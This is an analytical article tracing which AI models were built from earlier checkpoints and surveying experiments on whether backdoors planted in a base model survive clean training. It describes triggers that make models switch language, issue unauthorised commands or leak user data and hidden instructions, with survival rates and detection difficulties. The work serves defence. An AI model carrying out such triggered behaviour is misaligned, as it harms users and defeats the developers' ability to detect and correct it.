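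Analysts who favour a new base at GPT-5.2 also point to hardware. OpenAI designed GPT-4o to run on servers with 640 gigabytes of fast memory. By the end of 2025, the company may have had enough newer servers, with about 1,400 gigabytes each, to make a larger model practical. These analysts also expect that OpenAI would have tried a new architecture on a smaller model before committing to GPT-5.5. They concede that each of these arguments is weak alone and that few point to a particular date.

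If two models use different tokenizers, it is unlikely that the later one began as a direct copy of the whole earlier model, but a shared tokenizer is only weak evidence of inheritance. GPT-4.1 mini and nano use the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, yet according to Pokrass, OpenAI pretrained both of them from scratch.

Some analysts compare scores with reasoning switched off, hoping to see the base model without the effects of reasoning training. GPT-5's scores in this mode are close to GPT-4.1's, but the two could still have different bases, because a developer training a replacement may aim for the same level of performance. A large gap wouldn't rule out a shared base either. GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, 21.4 percentage points more than GPT-4o. If GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o share a base, that entire gain came from mid-training and post-training.

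### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5 came out, AI Futures Project's leading guess was that OpenAI would build it by post-training GPT-4.5 or a new base model of similar size. Epoch AI later argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had instead put more post-training into a smaller model.

Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training lets a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 took about $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, and the new methods could reduce the pretraining to $20 million while post-training stayed at $2 million. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could not have applied these methods to GPT-4.5 because experiments on such a large model would have taken more time or computing power than the company had while competitors were gaining on it.

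The savings estimates are rough, and Epoch AI warns that they vary with the benchmark. Even if they are exact, they make GPT-4.5 an unlikely base for GPT-5 but don't show which smaller base OpenAI used. Pretraining a new small model would have taken little compute by these figures, so low total compute is about as consistent with a new base model as with a reused GPT-4o. The death-date curves are stronger evidence of a connection between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1.

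GPT-5 may also have more than one base model. OpenAI launched it as a system with a router that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and the two need not share weights.

### Garlic, Spud and Doug

On 2 December 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI was developing a newly pretrained model code-named Garlic. According to 机器之心's account of the report, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told colleagues that the company had fixed important pretraining problems and had begun work on an even bigger model. GPT-5.2 came out nine days after the report, which seems too soon for a model still in development, so it is unclear whether Garlic became GPT-5.2, became a later release or was never released.

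The evidence for Spud is much better. In March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, citing The Information, reported that Altman had told staff that Spud's pretraining was finished and that he expected a very strong model within weeks. On 2 April, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described Spud "as a new base, as a new pre-train", according to the compilation *GPT 6*, which identifies Spud as GPT-5.5.

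A memo about finished pretraining, the doubled price and Brockman's remark all suggest that GPT-5.5 has a new full-size base, though some readers found Brockman's opening words, "I think of", suspiciously soft. A company that had heavily retrained an old base might well talk that way, but no other OpenAI release since GPT-4.5 has first-hand testimony this direct for a new full-size base. GPT-5.5 probably isn't a reworked GPT-4.5, because its death-date curve suggests that its original pretraining data ran to the very end of 2024, which is late for GPT-4.5's release in February 2025.

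In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) published a SemiAnalysis client note from 9 July that describes a much larger OpenAI model, code-named Doug, as "actively in the works". The note doesn't claim that pretraining had finished. Two days after publication, an X account that follows OpenAI's models said that Doug would be the company's largest pretraining run yet and was separate from GPT-6. 机器之心 then speculated that Doug was the bigger model Chen had promised in December. Spud fits that description at least as well, since its pretraining finished less than four months after Chen's remarks.

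### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without naming its base. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers diverse datasets, filtering and reinforcement learning, but not the starting checkpoint. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Astra was a new pretraining run. Brockman replied that OpenAI wasn't discussing internal details, though he called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 processors.

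OpenAI's statements hint at new pretraining. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits large investments in pretraining, along with reinforcement learning and alignment work. In the system card, OpenAI attributes part of Astra's better alignment to the composition of its pretraining data. A company can't change the data an old base was already trained on, so at least some pretraining must have happened after the data changed. OpenAI could have started from scratch or continued pretraining the GPT-5.5 base on a revised mixture. Brockman's "run" could also refer mainly to reinforcement learning, which now takes up a large share of training.

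Astra's name doesn't help identify its lineage. *GPT 6* reproduces a pre-launch press report that OpenAI had not decided whether to call Astra GPT-6 or GPT-5.7. A year earlier, Pokrass's colleague Josh McGrath had explained, in discussing GPT-4.1, that version numbers reflect what users will notice and not just the pretraining recipe.

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September, and their lineage is even less clear. OpenAI calls GPT-5.6 Sol the predecessor of GPT-6 Sol, but it may mean only the previous model in the product line, not the source of the starting weights. GPT-6 Sol performs much more like GPT-5.6 Sol than like Astra on cyber tests. In OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, for example, both Sols succeeded on one of the 22 targets, while Astra succeeded on ten. Either new post-training on the GPT-5.6 Sol base or distillation of Astra into a small new model would produce that pattern.

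### Anthropic and xAI

Outsiders have even less evidence about Anthropic. Its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the kinds of data and the stages of training but doesn't name a starting checkpoint. Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on several types of chip, including Google's, but this doesn't show whether either model began from earlier weights, because a developer can move a checkpoint between chip types. The available evidence is consistent with Anthropic having trained every Claude model from scratch or having reused checkpoints for years.

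xAI has been a little more forthcoming. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented scaled-up pretraining as the main advance behind Grok 3, and reinforcement learning on a scale comparable to pretraining as the advance behind Grok 4. This suggests that xAI took Grok 3's base and trained it much harder, and many outsiders have read it that way. But the announcement doesn't name the weights that Grok 4 started from. A new base of about the same size would fit the same story, and xAI would have had little reason to advertise it.

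### A change in the base and a change in one branch

Suppose a developer makes two releases from one base model $B$. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ stand for two rounds of post-training, the developer can arrange them side by side or one after the other:

$$\text{branches: } P_1(B),\; P_2(B) \qquad\qquad \text{chain: } P_1(B),\; P_2(P_1(B)).$$

As with Google's Flash models, a change already in the base $B$ reaches both releases whether or not they form a chain, but a change made during the first release's post-training, $P_1$, enters the second release's starting weights only if the second was trained from the first. Showing that two OpenAI models share a base therefore doesn't establish whether a change made while post-training one could have reached the other.

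Mid-training adds a level of inheritance between pretraining and post-training. If GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 started from GPT-4.1's refreshed base, as the death-date curves suggest, they would have inherited any changes made during that refresh, while o1, which came out earlier, would not. A change made during o1's reinforcement learning would have stayed in o1 unless OpenAI used o1's weights or outputs to train another model.

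The dispute over GPT-5.2 also affects which models could have inherited an alteration in GPT-4o's base. If the line ended at GPT-5.1, those models are GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. If it continued to GPT-5.4, the list also includes GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. An alteration made in a new GPT-5.2 base could have reached only those last three.

Branches are less isolated than the diagram implies, because developers train models on each other's outputs. The animal experiment suggests that when two models share a base, a trait can pass from one to the other through data that has no visible connection with the trait, so filtering the data for suspicious content might not stop it. However, the experiment tested a liking for an animal, which is very different from behaviour that appears only after a trigger, and it didn't test whether such behaviour can pass between models in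 the same way.

OpenAI now encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them more tightly, which makes them harder to tamper with. But if Astra started from an older checkpoint, these protections are no evidence of whether anyone tampered with that checkpoint before OpenAI introduced them.

| Model | Claimed base | Who claims it | Kind of evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | An older base, probably GPT-4o's | Pokrass for the reuse; outsiders for GPT-4o | Staff interviews, trait-transfer experiment, tokenizer | High for reuse, fairly high for GPT-4o |
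| GPT-4.1 mini and nano | New bases | Pokrass, in Latent Space | Staff interview | High |
| o1 | GPT-4o | AI Futures Project | Cutoff and price | Moderate |
| o3, as released | GPT-4.1 | AI Futures Project | Cutoff and price | Moderate to low |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o's, refreshed | SemiAnalysis, according to 机器之心; other analysts | Death-date curves, scores without reasoning | Moderate |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4.5 or one of similar size | AI Futures Project, before release | Forecast; Epoch AI's compute estimate contradicts it | Low |
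| GPT-5.2 | New base; sceptics say GPT-4o's | Outside analysts | Death-date curves, cutoff, price | Moderate to low |
| GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | Same as GPT-5.2 | Outside analysts | Identical cutoff | Moderate |
| GPT-5.5 | New base ("Spud") | Brockman, quoted in *GPT 6* | Staff remark, leaked memo, price | Fairly high |
| GPT-5.6 | Same as GPT-5.5 | Outside analysts | Forecast from the release pattern | Low |
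| GPT-6 Astra | Not disclosed | Nobody first-hand | Hints of new pretraining from OpenAI | Low for a fresh start |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Unknown | Nobody first-hand | Test scores only | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not disclosed | Nobody first-hand | Silence | None |
| Grok 4 | Grok 3's base | Outside readers of xAI's launch account | Emphasis on reinforcement learning | Moderate to low |

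## DeepSeek and Kimi: continued training of published weights

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers, publish their models' weights along with technical reports on the training. For many releases, readers can look up which checkpoint the developer started from and how many tokens of training it added.

### From V3 to V3.2

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights that uses about 37 billion of them for each token. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek made R1, the reasoning model that brought the company wide attention in January 2025, by applying different post-training to the same base model.

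The next base model, V3.1-Base, also started from V3's weights. In the V3.1 model card, DeepSeek describes it as "built upon the original V3 base checkpoint" by training on longer documents. One phase used 630 billion tokens in sequences of about 32,000, and the next used 209 billion in sequences of about 128,000. The total of 839 billion, usually quoted as 840 billion, is 5.7% of the 14.8 trillion tokens V3 was trained on.

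V3 had already gone through two context-extension phases. DeepSeek says the new ones were 10 and 3.3 times as long, so V3's must have used about 63 billion tokens each. The model card's wording leaves open whether DeepSeek went back to a checkpoint saved before V3's context extension and replaced the old phases, or started from the finished V3 base and added the new phases to them.

According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek built V3.2 from "a base checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus", the last version of V3.1. It trained the checkpoint on 2.1 billion tokens in a preparatory stage, then on 943.7 billion more. These two stages add up to 6.4% of the tokens in V3's original pretraining, and the V3.1 and V3.2 extensions together come to about 12%.

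In both steps, DeepSeek returned to a base checkpoint and repeated post-training, so V3.2's starting weights would not have included any changes made during V3.1's post-training.

### How continued pretraining works

Continued pretraining depends heavily on the learning rate, the size of each training step. Developers usually raise it at the start of pretraining, hold it high, and lower it towards the end so that the model can settle. A model learns new material slowly at that low final rate, so developers often raise the rate again, gradually because a sudden jump can damage what the model has learned. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a schedule that rises from zero three times, once at the start and twice more in the stage that extends the context. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a model family separate from Kimi K2 despite the name, describes gradually raising the rate again over 1,000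 steps when the team changed the largest model's data partway through pretraining.

The learning rate schedule also affects which checkpoint is best to reuse. Training can continue directly from a checkpoint saved while the rate is still high. The final checkpoint usually performs better, but the rate has to be raised again before further training changes it much. The K2-Horizon team kept the rate at its peak until the end of pretraining for all but the smallest model, and averaged the last few checkpoints instead of lowering the rate.

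A model trained only on new data tends to forget old skills, so developers mix in data similar to the old data, a practice called replay. For V3.2, DeepSeek used the same data distribution as in V3.1-Terminus's long-context training. Moonshot tested how abruptly it could introduce images, a new kind of data, within a fixed token budget. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports a text-knowledge score of 45.5 when images made up 10% of the data from the start, and 43.1 when they made up half of it but only in the last fifth of training. The more abrupt introduction scored lower, as expected, though the difference was small.

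### Replacing the attention mechanism in V3.2

A developer can also change a component and leave the other weights in place. In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. V3.2 adds a small network called an indexer, which scores the earlier tokens and passes only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones to the main attention. For a text of $L$ tokens with $k$ selected each time, this reduces the main attention's computation from order $L^2$ to order $Lk$.

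DeepSeek first froze all the old weights and trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps, to reproduce the existing attention pattern. It then switched the selection on and trained everything for 15,000 steps. The indexer learned only from the attention pattern throughout, while the main model learned only from next-token prediction.

When a text has fewer than 2,048 tokens, the indexer selects all of them, so switching it on doesn't change the model's output. OpenAI also wanted the output to stay the same when it enlarged its Dota network, but here that holds only for short inputs. A planted trigger in a short prompt would have worked as well immediately after the switch as before, but in a long document the indexer might leave out the token that carried it.

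The 15,000 steps that followed did not change ordinary behaviour much either. DeepSeek gave the experimental version, V3.2-Exp, the same post-training as V3.1-Terminus and found that the two had similar benchmark scores and close ratings on ChatbotArena, where people compare models' answers.

### How much of the old weights remains

The published training settings allow a rough estimate of how much of a checkpoint is left after further training. Most large runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of the decay and $u_t$ the update computed from batch $t$, then

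$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,u_t .$$

After $T$ steps, the copied weights $\theta_0$ are still in the sum, multiplied by

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T \approx e^{-\eta\lambda T}.$$

V3.2's main stage had $\eta = 7.3\times10^{-6}$ and $T = 15{,}000$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value DeepSeek later used for V4, the factor is $e^{-0.011}$, or about 0.99.

Full-length pretraining directly preserves much less of the starting weights. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained the smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, on 32 trillion tokens, mostly at a learning rate of $2.7\times10^{-4}$ and in batches of 75.5 million tokens, which makes roughly 424,000 steps. If a checkpoint went through a second full pretraining at these settings, the direct contribution of its old weights would shrink to $e^{-11.4}$ of its original size, about one part in 100,000.

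The factor describes only the values of the weights, and a model's behaviour can persist after those values fade. Each update depends on the current weights, and training rebuilds whatever helps to predict the data, so useful knowledge survives even as the values that first encoded it fade. If a trigger never appears in the training data, nothing in the training obviously rebuilds the model's response to it, but only experiments can show whether that response fades.

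By this estimate, the old weights move most when a developer trains for trillions of tokens at a high learning rate on new data. Replacing the attention mechanism in V3.2 moved them much less, because DeepSeek ran the main stage at one thirty-seventh of V4-Flash's peak learning rate, which is lower than V4-Flash's final rate. The indexer's learning rate was 137 times higher in its preparatory stage, but the indexer was new and had no inherited weights. Replaying earlier data limits the movement because the model already predicts that data well. Choosing a checkpoint doesn't itself change the weights, but it determines which alterations they already contain when training starts.

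Post-training is harder to place on this scale. DeepSeek spent more than 10% of the pretraining cost on it for V3.2. Its reinforcement learning objective includes a penalty,

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

which grows as the model's output probabilities $\pi_\theta$ move away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty tends to preserve behaviour on the training prompts, although DeepSeek found that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can work better. Reinforcement learning also has effects outside its subject. When Moonshot trained K2.5 on image tasks, its score on MMLU-Pro, a text-only knowledge test, rose from 84.7 to 86.4.

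### V4 and V4.1 as fresh starts

DeepSeek almost certainly started V4 from random weights. It pretrained the larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice V3's total. Both V4 runs began with short sequences of about 4,000 tokens, small batches and ordinary attention, although V3.2 could already handle 128,000 tokens with its indexer. A team continuing from V3.2 would have had little reason to return to these settings. DeepSeek also changed the optimiser, the attention and the connections between layers, and the smaller model, V4-Flash, has less than half as many weights as V3.

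Some doubt remains about V4-Pro, because it has the same number of layers (61) and width (7,168) as V3. V4 also uses V3's tokenizer with a few special tokens added, so DeepSeek could have copied at least the token embedding table, though nothing in its account of the training suggests that it did.

DeepSeek built V4's corpus on top of V3's, so the two generations could share a poisoned document even if they share no weights.

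V4.1-Flash, released on 9 September 2026, was "trained from scratch" on 45 trillion tokens, according to AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a repost of DeepSeek's model card. A copy hosted by DeepInfra contains the same sentence.

Within a generation, DeepSeek goes back to reusing weights. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes the refreshed V4-Flash of summer 2026 as a fine-tune. vLLM's guide to running V4.1-Flash, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, lists a 17 October update to the model that has the same architecture and tokenizer and differs only in its weights. DeepSeek reports that the update raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 31.2 to 42.3. The update came 38 days after the launch, so it was far more likely made by training the launch model further than by another 45-trillion-token run.

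### From Kimi K2 to K2.5 and K3

Moonshot pretrained K2, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). Its successor, K2.5, can also process images and video. Moonshot says it built K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images.

DeepSeek's extensions of V3 each used only about 6% as many tokens as V3's original pretraining, so "continued pretraining" covers very different amounts of change. If Moonshot had used V4-Flash's learning rate, batch size and weight decay for K2.5's 15 trillion tokens of continued pretraining, the direct contribution of K2's original weights would have shrunk to about half a percent of their values. Moonshot's settings may have been gentler. Still, K2.5 could be a direct descendant of K2 and retain very little of its original weights.

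Moonshot ran most of this training on sequences of 4,096 tokens and only later lengthened them to 262,144. This suggests that it started from a K2 pretraining checkpoint rather than the finished assistant.

K2.5 may also derive partly from another company's model. Its image component is a version of MoonViT, which Moonshot first trained from the weights of SigLIP, a vision model that Google published. The next generation doesn't seem to reuse those weights, since a set of third-party *Kimi K3* research notes describes the new image component as trained from scratch.

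K3 followed in July 2026, and the whole model was probably trained from scratch. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a network of 2.8 trillion weights with a new attention mechanism and 896 experts, 16 of which process each token. K2 has 384 experts and uses eight per token. According to the third-party notes, K3's training sequences began at about 8,000 tokens and grew to a million in four stages, although K2.5 could already handle 262,144.

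None of this is conclusive, because developers can fit new attention into old weights, as V3.2 shows, and can copy experts into a larger model. A better clue is Moonshot's claim that K3 improves "scaling efficiency" over K2 by about 2.5 times. This figure compares the compute two training recipes need to reach the same performance, and it would be hard to interpret if K3 had started from K2's weights. But the abstract does not name a starting point for the language model, so the evidence is weaker than for V4.1-Flash.

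### Coding models built on Moonshot's weights

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, built its model Composer 2 on K2.5. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor continued K2.5's pretraining on mostly code data. Most of the compute went to training on sequences of about 32,000 tokens. Cursor then extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens in a shorter phase, briefly fine-tuned the model on coding tasks with supervised learning, and applied reinforcement learning to the result.

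Cursor also tested the extra pretraining at three levels of compute on a smaller Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It found that continued pretraining led to better results after reinforcement learning. This gives firms that adopt someone else's weights a commercial reason to retrain them heavily, which moves the weights further from the original.

Moonshot released the post-trained checkpoint of K2.5. Unless Moonshot privately gave Cursor a base model, Composer 2 started from that checkpoint and could have inherited changes from K2.5's post-training as well as its pretraining. DeepSeek avoided inheriting post-training changes by returning to a base checkpoint each time, but an outside firm can only start from weights the maker makes available.

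The American company Cognition announced SWE-2.1, a coding model, in November 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*, a news aggregator, cites a report in The New Stack that Cognition trained the model with reinforcement learning on an open-weight Moonshot model. This evidence is second-hand, and the aggregator doesn't specify which Moonshot model was used. If it was K3, SWE-2.1 probably has no weights from K2. If it was K2.5, SWE-2.1 and Composer 2 share an ancestor.

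| Model | Started from | Pretraining tokens added | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1-Base | V3 base | 839 billion | Developer's model card |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus | 946 billion | Developer's report |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash and V4-Pro | Almost certainly random weights | 32 and 33 trillion | Inference from the developer's report |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Random weights | 45 trillion | Reposted model card |
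| Kimi K2.5 | K2 | About 15 trillion | Developer's report |
| Kimi K3 | Probably random weights | Unknown | Inference from design and training |
| Composer 2 | K2.5 | Unknown | Developer's report |
| SWE-2.1 | An unnamed Moonshot model | Unknown | Press report |

### Descendants beyond the maker's reach

If Google found an alteration in a closed Gemini checkpoint, it could look up which of its own models had started from that checkpoint, then withdraw or retrain them. DeepSeek has no complete record of the models that started from V3.1, because it published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute them without informing DeepSeek. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, showed 229,363 downloads of V3.1 in one month. That figure is not a reliable count of users, since it can include repeated and automated downloads, but DeepSeek could not contact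 all of the users anyway.

Some of the copies are easy to find. FriendliAI hosts one, the *DeepSeek V3.1 Base archive*. NVIDIA (2026) released a compressed version of the updated V4-Flash a month after DeepSeek's update, with a notice that NVIDIA had not developed the model. AMAImedia credits both DeepSeek's original and another user's converted copy for its copy of V4.1-Flash, which is dated the day of DeepSeek's launch.

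DeepSeek controls only its own service. TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that the company retired V4-Pro, but this does not remove the model from anyone else's computers. Publishing a repaired version does not replace the copies people already run, either. vLLM's guide recommends the October update of V4.1-Flash but still lists the September weights, and whoever runs the model has to choose to switch. A company that had trained the September weights further for its own product would also have to repeat that training.

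Publishing weights makes models easier to inspect. Magic could test the base models of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 directly, and anyone with both checkpoints can subtract V3-Base from V3.1-Base to see which weights changed. But this works only when the weights are available. Cursor offers Composer 2 as a service, so outsiders can't compare its weights with K2.5's. Hugging Face's family trees depend on what uploaders declare, so identifying an undeclared descendant requires evidence from the model itself.

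## Clean training from an altered checkpoint: what survived in experiments

Most experiments on whether a planted behaviour survives clean training (training on data that never shows the behaviour) use models with fewer than ten billion weights and far less data than a laboratory uses to train a new release. The results range from almost complete survival to almost none.

### More pretraining on clean text

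Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the experiment that most resembles continued pretraining. They used the 6.9-billion-weight version of Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia's makers published checkpoints from training along with the optimiser's state, so anyone can resume training from a checkpoint.

The team took the checkpoint from step 142,000 of 143,000 and trained it on five batches of poisoned text, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. They then trained it on ordinary text for the remaining 995 steps. Four poisoned batches were enough to make the attack succeed at a high rate. That rate fell "approximately logarithmically" during the clean steps, but the team still calls the attack "somewhat successful" at the end of training.

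A logarithmic decline has the form

$$A(t) \approx A_1 - b\,\log_{10} t,$$

where $A(t)$ is the attack success rate after $t$ clean steps, $A_1$ the rate after one step, and $b$ the number of percentage points lost each time the number of steps grows tenfold. Take invented values of $A_1 = 100\%$ and $b = 10$. The first 1,000 steps bring the rate down to 70%, and the next 1,000 remove only three more points. The formula can't hold forever, because it eventually gives negative rates.

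Each step covered 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the clean training used about 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7% of Pythia's full run. The team also kept the learning rate at the lowest value in the schedule. The short training and the low learning rate both made the alteration more likely to survive.

Clean training also made the alteration harder to notice. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German on phrases that only resembled the trigger, but clean training quickly removed most of these false alarms. On eight standard benchmarks, the altered model scored within one percentage point of the original.

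In another experiment, Souly and colleagues started from Pythia's halfway checkpoint and planted the same behaviour using three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. They waited until the attack success rate was close to 100%, then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or 3.6 billion tokens. All three rates declined slowly, but at different speeds. One version's rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. A short test may therefore not even show which of two alterations will last longer. With only three cases, the team declined to say what causes the difference.

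### Clean post-training on an altered base

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put altered base models through all the usual stages of post-training. They pretrained three models from random weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it from poisoned documents. The planted behaviour was to issue an unauthorised command. They then used clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

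The team compared two designs of poisoned document. It also compared triggers that were a rare string with triggers that were ordinary text a user's request might contain. The table gives the attack success rate per attempt for the stronger design with the ordinary-text trigger, averaged over three runs.

| Model size | After poisoned pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
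|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.1% | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |

In the two larger models, clean fine-tuning made the planted behaviour far more frequent. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learned the conversation format used in their tests. Fine-tuning taught it the format, and the behaviour appeared along with the ability to act as an agent. Testing only the base checkpoint would have badly underestimated the alteration's effect.

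The other design rarely produced the command. Even when a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced it, the final success rate was 3.2% in the largest model with the ordinary-text trigger, and the rate never exceeded 1% with the rare string. The rates were already close to zero after pretraining, so it is unclear whether the base models had failed to learn the behaviour or post-training had kept it from appearing.

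The paper's headline figure of 92.7% for the largest model also comes from that generous count. The two ways of counting together give some information about how the behaviour is distributed. If every prompt had the same chance $p$ of success per attempt, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

For the rare string in the largest model, $p$ was 1.8%, which would give 44%, but the team measured 10.5%. The successes must therefore be concentrated on a minority of prompts, so a tester who knew the trigger but tried it in only a few requests could easily miss the behaviour.

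The results also depended heavily on chance. The three runs of the 1.7-billion-weight model differed only in their random seeds, yet their final rates per attempt ranged from 1.5% to 25.7%, so a survival rate measured in a single run is unreliable.

Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as severe in frontier models, since the rate rose with size throughout. They may be right, but three sizes are limited evidence. The number of training tokens per weight also changed with size, because all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. That is about 167 tokens per weight for the smallest model and 25 for the largest.

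### Fine-tuning that left the behaviour and fine-tuning that removed it

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, started from models already fine-tuned to leak user data when a trigger appeared. They then trained tool-using models with three and seven billion weights on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, and the attack success rate stayed above 90%. They trained web-browsing agents on the original training set with every poisoned example removed, and the rate stayed at 100%.

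These cases are severe, because poisoned examples had made up half of the earlier fine-tuning data for the tool-using models and a quarter for the web agents, far more than an attacker could expect to get past a careful developer. But Boisvert and colleagues also took a seven-billion-weight model whose fine-tuning data was only 5% poisoned and gave it three passes of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. Its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, so the training didn't penalise a model for leaking data while completing it. OpenAI Five kept its useless block of 128 numbers for much the same reason.

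In *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), the planted behaviour only partly survived clean fine-tuning. The model was trained to reveal the developer's hidden instructions when the input reached a certain length. Before further training, the attack success rate reached 100% on inputs safely past that length. After clean fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by subject, it was about 40%. The model sorted articles almost as accurately as one fine-tuned from an unaltered base (91.55% against 91.68%), so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

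In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) placed an alteration in weights of robot-control models that clean fine-tuning barely changes. After clean fine-tuning, the mean attack success rate in simulation was 91.0%, compared with 38.8% for an earlier method.

Souly and colleagues got the opposite result in other experiments. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, first on data that planted a behaviour and then only on harmless examples. After 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however much poisoned data the model had seen. Boisvert and colleagues gave their tool-using models at most a twentieth as many clean examples, which may explain part of the disagreement. It doesn't explain why the behaviour survived in the web agents, whose clean set came from a collection of about 45,000 examples. Those agents were more heavily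 poisoned, which is a plausible reason, but neither team tested it.

Clean data removes a planted behaviour fastest when it contradicts that behaviour. Souly and colleagues trained their altered Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the German-switching behaviour almost disappeared within 250 steps. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. They suspect that the service adjusts relatively few weights, which would make an alteration planted through it easier to undo. None of these examples contained the trigger. For the cooking assistant that rhymes in response to the word "marmalade", comparable training would reward plain prose answers to requests written in verse.

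A developer can choose such data only after guessing what the hidden behaviour is. Ordinary safety training happens to include such data for some behaviours, because it discourages harmful answers in general. It does little to counter an unexpected change of language or a command that looks routine.

Hu and colleagues cite the earlier poisoning paper by Souly and colleagues as evidence that planted behaviours survive supervised and preference training. This misreads at least the pretraining experiments, where Souly and colleagues write that the planted behaviours did not survive post-training. They also point to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, in which behaviours planted by fine-tuning survived safety training, and did so more often in larger models.

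| Experiment | Clean training | Attack success rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, late Pythia checkpoint | 2.1 billion tokens of pretraining | High | Lower, still "somewhat successful" |
| Souly and colleagues, halfway Pythia checkpoint | At least 3.6 billion tokens of pretraining | Near 100% | Slow decline, at varying speed |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | 2,000 examples opposing the behaviour | High | Near 0% |
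| Souly and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 100,000 harmless examples | Varied with the amount of poison | Near 0% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, stronger design, ordinary-text trigger | All three stages of post-training | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, tool use | Up to 5,000 examples | Above 90% | Above 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, tool use | Three passes of reinforcement learning on 200 tasks | 99.7% | 99.6% |
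| Wen and colleagues | Fine-tuning on an unrelated task | Up to 100% | About 40% |

### The distance from a real successor run

DeepSeek's V3.1 and V3.2 extensions each used 400 to 450 times as much text as the clean training in the late-checkpoint Pythia experiment.

Counting tokens may overstate the gap, however, because DeepSeek used very large batches. V3.2's main stage took 15,000 steps, about 15 times the 995 clean steps on Pythia. The number of steps may matter more than the number of tokens. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn a behaviour, and the same could be true of losing it.

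The size of the steps matters as well. Common optimisers rescale each update so that a weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta_t$ at step $t$. Adding up the learning rates therefore gives a rough ceiling on how far training can carry a single weight:

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t .$$

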